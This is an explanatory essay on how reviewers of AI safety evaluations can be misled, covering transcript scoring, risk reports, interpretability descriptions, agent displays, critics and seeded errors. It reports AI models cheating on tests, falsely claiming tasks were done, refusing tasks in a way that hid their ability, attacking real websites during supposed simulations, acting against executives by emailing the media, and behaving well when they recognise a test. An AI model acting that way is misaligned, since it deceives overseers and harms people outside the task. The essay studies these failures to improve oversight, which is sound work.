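Before a powerful AI model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it could do serious harm and whether it tends to do so. Each test produces a transcript that records the task, what the model wrote, the tools it used and what those tools returned. People or AI systems turn the transcripts into scores and summaries, staff use these to write a report, and a decision-maker reads the report and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Errors can enter at every step, and the decision-maker has usually seen very little of the source material.

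### From transcripts to scores and summaries

Sometimes nobody reads a test's transcripts in time to catch a failure. In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real websites during tests that should have been simulations. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, citing Anthropic's own account, dates the first incident to April and the start of Anthropic's transcript review to 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

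Evaluators who do look at their transcripts can find that a score did not mean what it seemed to mean. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. Newer models did better by this measure, and the newest from each developer solved 55%.

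Staff then read some of the failed attempts and used simple programs to count and search the messages. They found that one model, which they call B4, had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it typically entered them through the tool for submitting answers. Each refusal counted as a failure, so a reader could have concluded that the model was unable to do the tasks when it was refusing to do them. The difference matters because somebody may later find a way to make the model comply.

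Readers also cannot tell from the score how much the refusals lowered it. Suppose a model that tries a task solves it 20% of the time. With ten attempts at each task, it will solve 89% of the tasks at least once. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, the score falls only to 78%. If it instead refuses every attempt at the same 30% of tasks, the score falls to 62%, and the test does not measure its ability on those tasks.

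B4 refused often enough that someone who read ten of its transcripts at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal. But if a model does something dangerous in one transcript out of 1,000, a reader needs to read about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Evaluators therefore use AI systems to do much of the reading. AISI had a language model label the messages in some of its transcripts, but the model saw one message at a time and could choose only from a fixed list of labels. AISI calls this method rudimentary, and it treated the labels as accurate when it presented the results.

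CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a more elaborate system. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, wanted to know when models had gained credit on a test by cheating, but had too many transcripts to read them all. It gives each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test, the intended solution and the original score. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, explains why it counts as cheating, rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combines the answers, and has reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

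The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence and check whether the AI was right. This helps only with false alarms, because a case of cheating that all three AI reviewers missed has no message numbers attached. Averaging can also hide a strong warning. If an AI reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, confidences of 9, 4 and 0 average 4.3 and the case is dropped, while three 5s would keep it in. A person who read the justification for the 9 might have found it convincing.

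AI did even more of the work when Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. A version of Anthropic's Claude invented situations and played the other characters in them, producing thousands of long conversations. Claude also scored the conversations and wrote summaries. The researchers based their conclusions on those summaries and their own review. They found no model "egregiously misaligned", meaning grossly at odds with what its developers intend, but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to help with misuse.

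Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores have no absolute meaning, because they depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. Clear differences in score between models, however, generally reflected differences that people could see in the transcripts. Decision-makers can therefore rely on the charts more for comparing models than for judging whether a model's score is low enough.

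One of the published examples shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-4.1 controls the water supply of a city where luxury hotels get over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives try to undo its changes, it "autonomously decides" to email the media, according to the published parts of Claude's summary. Bowman and colleagues add that the model's instructions had stressed its autonomy, and that the testing AI, after mentioning the possibility of alerting the public in its notes, gave the model a message about a file of press contacts. The model did choose to write to the reporters, but someone who read only the summary excerpts would probably think the idea was its own.

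### From the written report to the verdict

The people who write a report can misdescribe what was tested as easily as an AI can. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company revised a passage about its monitoring system to make clear that testers had tried to defeat one key component and not the full system. A reviewer who read the original passage for plausibility would have had little reason to question it, since testing the whole system is normal. Finding the error required a record of what the testers had attacked.

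A one-phrase verdict leaves out most of what a report contains. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can't tell from either phrase how sure the company was.

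In this case, Anthropic included a review of the report written by Claude, which supplied some of the missing doubt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Claude also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway.

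Some of the people who oversee these decisions get a further layer of summary. In April 2026, Anthropic began formally requiring regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The trust may also ask outsiders to review a risk report, which can show it what a briefing leaves out. As thezvi points out, it had not done so for the August report.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and disagreed with the company about how much its tests prove. METR (2026) found the evidence mostly clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed most about the "sensitivity" of the alignment assessment, the part that looks for misaligned goals. Sensitivity here presumably means the probability that the assessment would find such goals if the model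 had them, which is a hit rate for whole models rather than d'.

The hit rate is worth arguing about because it affects how much a clean result should reassure a reader. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the assessment would find such a goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.5%. If it would find the goal only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to 3.6%. The sentence "we found no dangerous goals" is true in both cases, so a reader who checks only for false statements will not notice the difference.

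Evaluators can't easily measure this hit rate, because they have no collection of models known to have developed dangerous goals by themselves. They can train models to misbehave and see whether the tests detect it, but a goal that arises naturally may be harder to find. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic held that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous, since such a model would have a reason to behave well when tested. The hit rate would then be lowest for the most dangerous models.

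METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's reporting, which argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still be right, but readers would have to believe it for reasons the report didn't give. METR published its review of the original text together with an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

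### The argument that AI-written safety research will mislead its reviewers

Developers hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research on making later systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could produce safety assessments that are convincing and badly wrong. The researchers, who work at AISI, deliberately leave aside AIs that sabotage the research. They are concerned with AIs that do the work as trained, and with an assessment that estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

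1. Safety research includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. One is deciding how much a test in a simulated office says about a model's behaviour in a real one.
2. AIs learn from human approval, so the errors that remain in their work will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.
3. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
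4. Pieces of AI research share errors, because the same model, or models with similar training, produced them.
5. Anyone who combines the results without allowing for these shared errors will therefore be too confident that the next model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an unfamiliar kind of mistake, in which an AI names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. They add that AIs can produce more research than people have time to check, and may one day rely on arguments that people can't follow. Human research also contains errors that go unnoticed at first, but in most fields later experiments expose them. If an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, the error might come to light only after the model is released.

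Their warning about combining results applies even if every paper is sound on its own. They imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the probability of scheming would fall to 0.1%.

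Now suppose there is still a 10% chance, after everyone has read the papers, that the shared theory is wrong and that the papers therefore say nothing about scheming. The probability becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

which is about 50 times as high. An eleventh paper that relies on the same theory would hardly change it.

People who ignore errors that several papers share become too confident in whatever the evidence favours. Ten alarming papers with the same flaw could therefore also delay a safe model. Bowkis and colleagues focus on false reassurance because it could do much more damage.

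### Which steps have evidence behind them

The evidence that human judgement fails on tasks without clear criteria is largely historical. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence for it. Experiments can't easily test the claim, because researchers can't count a reviewer's mistakes when nobody agrees on the right answer. The closest evidence comes from research where the errors are already known. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams that checked published papers missed 85% of these errors on average. Bowkis and colleagues propose further tests on questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on research problems that have since been solved.

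Some experimental evidence supports the claim that training on approval leaves the errors people miss. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers after models were trained this way, although the models were small and other researchers dispute part of the training setup. A related problem can affect large models. Evaluators often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning is less informative if training has rewarded the model for making it look good. According to Anthropic's August report, as quoted by thezvi, the process that calculates rewards accidentally had access to the reasoning in 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, and in between 0.2% and 2.7% of episodes for other recent models. Anthropic reportedly believes that this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning.

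Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests of current models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task. These figures are good evidence that AIs produce misleading work, but the developers had to detect that work to count it, so the figures don't show that reviewers can't detect it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today, but predict that this will change as the tasks become harder to verify.

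AI mistakes may be harder to catch because they are unlike human ones, but this is still a conjecture. The file name example illustrates the idea well, but nobody has used it to measure how many such mistakes reviewers miss. Unfamiliar mistakes could even make review more effective in some cases. A colleague who shares a human author's assumptions tends to overlook the same things, while an AI's mistake may be obvious to a reviewer because no person would make it.

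Shared errors are better documented. All the AI systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven deletions, and in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues the same worthless information lowered the average scores of seven out of eight AI judges. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models may be another case, because Claude designed the conversations, took part in them, summarised them and scored them. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from the scorer, except where a model named itself, which should have prevented crude favouritism. But Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues. Hiding names also doesn't help with faults that Claude doesn't regard as faults. This evidence doesn't establish that AI research has more shared errors than human research, as the argument requires. Human scientists can share errors too, because they read the same papers and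 follow the same fashions.

The last step follows by arithmetic if people neglect the shared errors. In simpler cases, some professionals do neglect them, such as the radiologists who treated an AI's information as independent of their own.

A critic could still argue that overconfidence isn't inevitable, because people who know that their evidence may share a flaw can allow for it. Anthropic's August report suggests that they can. According to thezvi, the company's argument began with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if that one was false. Together the claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

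Such an allowance limits how far evidence like the ten papers can lower the estimated risk. If reviewers always keep a 10% chance that all the evidence shares an unknown flaw, no amount of similar research can bring the probability of scheming below 5%. An organisation that wants a lower figure must find a different kind of evidence or decide that 10% is too pessimistic. There are no clear criteria for how large the allowance should be, so the critic's solution depends on the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust. It is still better than treating the papers as independent, because other people can dispute a stated 10%.

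Developers might also avoid rewarding persuasive errors by training research AIs only on tasks with checkable results, such as predicting how an experiment will turn out. Bowkis and colleagues object that developers would then have to trust the skill to carry over to tasks whose results nobody can check. This is a real difficulty, but people face a similar one when they judge a scientist's opinion on an open question by that scientist's record on settled ones.

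### Descriptions of what happens inside a model

If a model can behave well because it recognises a test, evaluators have a reason to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Researchers study its activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. People can't read these directly, so they use tools to interpret them and, increasingly, AIs that describe them in words. The reviewer then has a fluent report on data they couldn't understand themselves.

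In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted the output of interpretability tools. This was before AIs wrote the descriptions, when the tools mostly produced charts of how a model used its inputs.

A common method is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler patterns called features. One feature might be active when a text mentions contracts. Researchers give an AI some passages that activate a feature strongly and others that don't, and the AI writes a short description of what the feature responds to.

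Researchers can test such a description by checking whether it predicts when the feature will be active in new passages. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two AI models each wrote one-sentence descriptions and then tried to predict a feature's activity from the other's description. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. A model working from its own descriptions might repeat its mistakes or predict correctly from wording too vague for anyone else to use. But both tests compare the predictions with the feature's measured activity, so a description can't pass just because it sounds right.

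A description that is too broad can still score well. Suppose a feature is active only in passages about ending a contract, and the AI describes it as "legal language". If the inactive passages in the test come from random articles, few will be legal, and the description will predict almost perfectly which passages activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also includes harder comparisons, with passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. A reviewer who sees only the description and a high score can't tell which comparison produced the score.

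People have checked some of these descriptions, but mostly for plausibility. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated how plausible they found the interpretations of 40 features, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on whether an interpretation passed in 92.5% of cases. One person's verdicts matched the automated system's for 38 of the 40 features, and the other's for 37. This is useful evidence that the system can predict what people find plausible. However, the system and both people may approve an interpretation that is plausible but false.

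### Descriptions that identify without being true

Natural language autoencoders are a newer method that describes a whole activation in ordinary English. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and here the information has to pass through a written description. Training rewards descriptions that allow the original activation to be reconstructed. The method needs no human labels, which makes it practical for very large models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues against treating these descriptions as explanations.

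The objection is that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true. For example, the sentence "the model suspects that this is a test" might help distinguish one activation from others even if the model suspects no such thing.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on this, using an AI in place of the person who would monitor a model. The experiment compared a true account of an activation with eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account won every comparison, so the descriptions contained plenty of information. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the true account won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. On the bell-curve model of suspicion, these figures correspond to a d'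 of about 0.2 to 0.5, lower than that of Reviewer C, who objected almost at random.

The researchers had expected fluent falsehoods to be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps that changed the same number of words. Instead, the word swaps were slightly harder to reject, and the true account beat them no more often than chance. The difference was modest and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, but the result doesn't support the idea that fluency hid the errors here. The descriptions seem to have lacked the information needed to reject false claims, whether or not they were well written, and reading more sceptically wouldn't supply that information.

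People already use this kind of description to judge safety. In discussing whether Anthropic's models might secretly recognise tests, thezvi counts the evidence from natural language autoencoders as some reassurance. How reassuring that evidence should be depends on whether the descriptions' specific claims are true, and a description's success at identifying an activation doesn't show that they are.

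An AI stand-in may judge differently from a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well human reviewers would do. The closest experiments with people concern explanations of a model's predictions or answers. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), eight people looked at words that a model had used to spot fake reviews. When they saw only the words, all eight were confused, and some invented reasons unrelated to how the model worked. When an AI suggested broader language patterns behind the words, they examined the suggestions with some care but tended to accept those that matched their own rules of thumb. A reviewer who judges explanations this way would accept a false one that fits what they already believe.

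Extra detail can make a bad model look better. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a study in which 83 people judged whether candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that discriminated by race or gender. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw even more information. The conclusion was that the added information, or "trust junk", led to unjustified support for the model. Checking the added facts would not have protected participants, because an accuracy figure can be correct even if the model is unfair. With 27 or 28 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

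*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) covers explanations of an AI's answers, including the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes. With 25 people in each condition, it found that such text persuaded people to accept more answers as correct. It measures the harm as "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those that a person accepted:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

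False trust was lowest when people saw both the merits and demerits of an answer. This could mean that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just that they became more suspicious, since either change would lower false trust. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example are about equally good at telling right from wrong, but on a test where half the answers are wrong, their false trust would be 18% and 32%.

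## Review procedures that change how many errors are caught

Someone who rejects more wrong statements may have become better at recognising them or just more willing to object. To judge a review procedure, an organisation therefore needs to know the share of errors that reviewers catch, the share of correct statements that they reject, and how long they take. If reviewers catch more errors but also reject more correct statements, the procedure may only have made them more willing to object. That can still be worthwhile when a missed error does great harm. A procedure can also make reviewers less willing to object, as happened when Beck and colleagues required people to type in a correction.

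Review procedures that sound sensible often fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on human decisions with AI advice, examined whether interventions helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Seven studies found an improvement, five found harm and six found no clear effect. The studies tested different interventions on different tasks, so some procedures may work reliably, but an organisation can't assume that its own will.

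### Judging before reading the report

Reviewers who record their own judgement before opening a report can't anchor that judgement on the report's score. They can then decide how much weight to give the score.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves. Giving a provisional answer did not make the work take longer.

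Reviewers who make their own judgement before reading a report can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made their own estimates first, yet more than half of their switches to the AI's side were mistakes. But the first estimates made it possible to count those switches. An organisation that keeps reviewers' judgements from before and after they read a report can see how much its reports change those judgements, and how often the change is in the wrong direction.

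Explanations don't seem to be a good substitute for an independent judgement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made fewer mistakes than every group that saw one, including the groups that also saw highlighted text or the AI's reasoning. Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and online participants in 76%.

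Judging the work before reading the AI's report is practical when the report is a score for a short piece of work. When the report is a summary of twelve clinical notes, the reviewer would have to read all twelve first, so the summary would save no time. A hospital could do this for a small random sample of summaries. This would not protect the other summaries, but the hospital would learn how often an independent reading disagrees with the AI's.

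### Forcing a pause

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use tools such as checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In work with AI, these functions are meant to counter automation bias.

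Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them to appear, or answer before seeing them and then decide whether to change their answer.

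| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forced pause more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the pause made no significant difference to the share of right answers. The averages imply that it reduced people's success with correct suggestions from about 72% to about 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing functions reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

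On these figures, people rejected 52% of wrong suggestions, up from 36%, and about 33% of correct ones, up from about 28%. In signal detection terms, the pause seems to have made people somewhat more discerning (d' rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) and more willing to reject suggestions (the criterion fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.2).

Whether a forced pause is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same gains and losses applied to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, then for every 100 suggestions, reviewers who had to pause would give about 1 more right answer where the AI was wrong and about 5 fewer where it was correct. The pause would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

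The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions. A hospital that imposed a 30-second wait on every summary would also have to consider how long its doctors would tolerate it and whether they would use the time to think about the patient.

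Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions were least effective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, although one would expect these people to need them most.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes, as Lijo's model does, that people check when the expected benefit exceeds the effort, which may explain why the results vary. On this view, a forcing function changes that comparison by making some of the effort unavoidable. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task independently. If a report offers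 no easy way to check a claim, reviewers who are given a pause may spend it rereading the report.

An employer could instead make checking more worthwhile by paying for accuracy. The bonus offered by Beck and colleagues made no meaningful difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could ask an AI that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on these questions. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without AI reached 27%. It also raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% among people without AI.

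### Checking each statement against its source

A reviewer who opens the source for every sentence is less likely to approve a summary because most of it is right or because it reads well. Checking this way counters selective attention and the effects of fluency, and it produces a clear record of which sentences have support.

Links to sources make AI suggestions easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in correct and incorrect AI suggestions alike. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. Explanations thus seem to have made people less willing to object, while sources helped them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One would expect this if a source contains evidence that the AI did not write.

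Checking every sentence of a summary may take a doctor longer than reading the notes. At 20 seconds per sentence, a 50-sentence summary takes about 17 minutes. Reviewers could instead check every sentence in the sections where errors are common or dangerous, such as the care plan, and a random sample of sentences elsewhere.

Links also don't reveal what a summary leaves out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start with the important facts in the source and look for each one in the summary. A short list of facts that every summary must contain, such as allergies and changes in medication, would make this practical.

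### Showing people what an AI agent did

When an AI agent carries out a long task, the source material is a record of everything it did, which is usually too long to check line by line. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but in *Looks Fine to Me*, the defects participants most needed to find were those the tests had missed.

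In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better display of an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web for its user. Its normal display lists the agent's steps, summarizes groups of steps, and shows screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

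In the first study, participants used the normal display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts were wrong. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

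Participants complained that the display was long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer or checked further only if something seemed unlikely. An invented ticket price can look plausible, so checking this way would not have revealed it.

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
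- A written summary linked its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, marked which requirements the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made.

Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked summary and 15 with the specification. Of the 12 correct answers, they misjudged one with the flowchart, two with the linked summary and none with the specification. Participants therefore seem to have been better at telling wrong answers from correct ones with the specification, but each display came with different tasks, so those tasks may have been easier. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other displays.

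The flowchart may have performed poorly because it emphasises the order of the steps, which gives reviewers a reason to approve an answer without showing them the mistake in it. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still read the wrong price from one of them.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full display, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. The counts in the first two rows of the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

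| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. The increase came entirely from two fewer false alarms, and people missed as many errors as before. They found errors about 40 seconds faster, but the confidence interval includes zero.

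More worryingly, people using the new display were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one. If they had rechecked only their least confident verdicts, they would have tended to revisit errors they had already found. The interval for this increase in false confidence is very wide and barely excludes zero, but a faster interface could easily hide the risk.

The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a tick. Many participants also opened the browser and redid the task, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. People with less time or patience might have depended on the display more.

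*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) describes an AI monitor that reads an agent's work, picks out decisions the user ought to check and points to the evidence for each. One such decision is dropping incomplete records from a dataset, which may be reasonable but changes which people the analysis describes. The method sorts the material into linked groups of evidence before the monitor reads it.

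Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors on 100 records of real coding sessions. The monitors had to identify a decision that the user later objected to, without seeing the objection. With the sorted evidence, the best two monitors pointed to at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 61% of sessions, up from 55% with the original record. They also tried the method on five research tasks. In one, an agent's connection checks had passed only because the agent had reused a saved response, and the monitor reported that nobody had tested the live connection.

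These experiments tested the monitors, not the people who would read their warnings. Human reviewers checked the benchmark's answers, but that doesn't show whether users catch more errors with the monitor. Such a test is worth running because reviewers using Magentic-UI also liked having the important points picked out for them. A user whose monitor misses the key evidence in four sessions out of ten may be worse off if they take the lack of a warning to mean there is nothing to check.

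### A second AI that criticises the first

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's report and shows them to the reviewer. It can counter the effect of fluency, because the reviewer sees the report alongside an argument against it. It can also counter selective attention, because it directs the reviewer to particular statements.

AI-written critiques can help reviewers find more errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that they helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than people paid to review it, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human reviewers mainly helped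 by reducing false alarms.

How much a critic adds depends on what the reviewer does with statements it leaves alone. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors without help and a critic flags a random 50% of them. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag and checks the remaining statements as carefully as before, the two together catch

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 80%

Now suppose the reviewer checks less carefully when the critic flags nothing. In the mammography study from Nottingham, the median reader found 71% of cancers when working alone but only 39% when the tool had missed them. If the reviewer's 60% catch rate fell in the same proportion, to 33%, the two together would catch about 66% of errors, and most of the benefit would disappear. If it fell below 20%, the reviewer would do better without the critic.

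The critic's flags also help less if it finds the same errors as the reviewer or shares blind spots with the AI that wrote the report. Litvak's test found shared blind spots among AI reviewers. A critic from a different developer, with access to the source, is more likely to find new errors.

Reviewers can also make a critic less independent by telling it what they think. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied people who did a ranking task while conversing with an AI. Users' mistakes spread into the AI's answers, which worsened both its advice and the users' final performance. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings but did not stop the errors from spreading. A critic should therefore receive the report and the source before the reviewer's opinion.

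### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organisation rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because it doesn't know how many the reports contain. It can find out by adding known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, a method that software engineers call error seeding. This measures the combined effect of the reviewers' biases and can show whether another procedure has helped, but it doesn't correct any particular bias.

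Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a set of reports and the reviewers catch 12. The estimated hit rate is 12/20, or 60%. With so few errors, chance could have affected the result considerably. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.60, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 39% to 78%. The manager therefore can't tell whether the reviewers catch most errors or fewer than half. To know the rate to within about 10 points either way, the manager would need to plant roughly 90 errors.

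The hit rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain in the reports. If the reviewers found 9 real errors, and their 60% hit rate also applies to real errors, the reports originally contained about 9/0.60 = 15, so about 6 remain. With a hit rate of 78%, between 2 and 3 would remain, and with 39%, about 14.

All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The quickest way to plant an error is to change a digit or reverse a word, and such errors are often easy to spot. If the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 9 real errors they found came from about 30, and the reports still contain about 21, not 6. Planting more errors of the same kind would only make the manager more certain of the wrong number. Beck and colleagues found an even larger difference between spelling errors and errors that required an understanding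 of the rules.

The best planted errors are copies of real ones that somebody found later, in the same proportions. They should include omissions, which are easy to create by deleting a sentence. Sun and colleagues used a more systematic method to test AI monitors. They made 500 software changes that each altered a documented behaviour but passed all the existing tests, then wrote a new test for each one that revealed the change. This method excludes errors that a routine check would find, but the remaining errors could still be obvious to a person who reads the code, so it also needs a trial with human reviewers.

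Planting too many errors can also inflate the hit rate through the prevalence effect. For example, adding 20 errors to 1,000 statements that contain 10 real errors triples the error rate. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem in their mammography study by adding cancers slowly.

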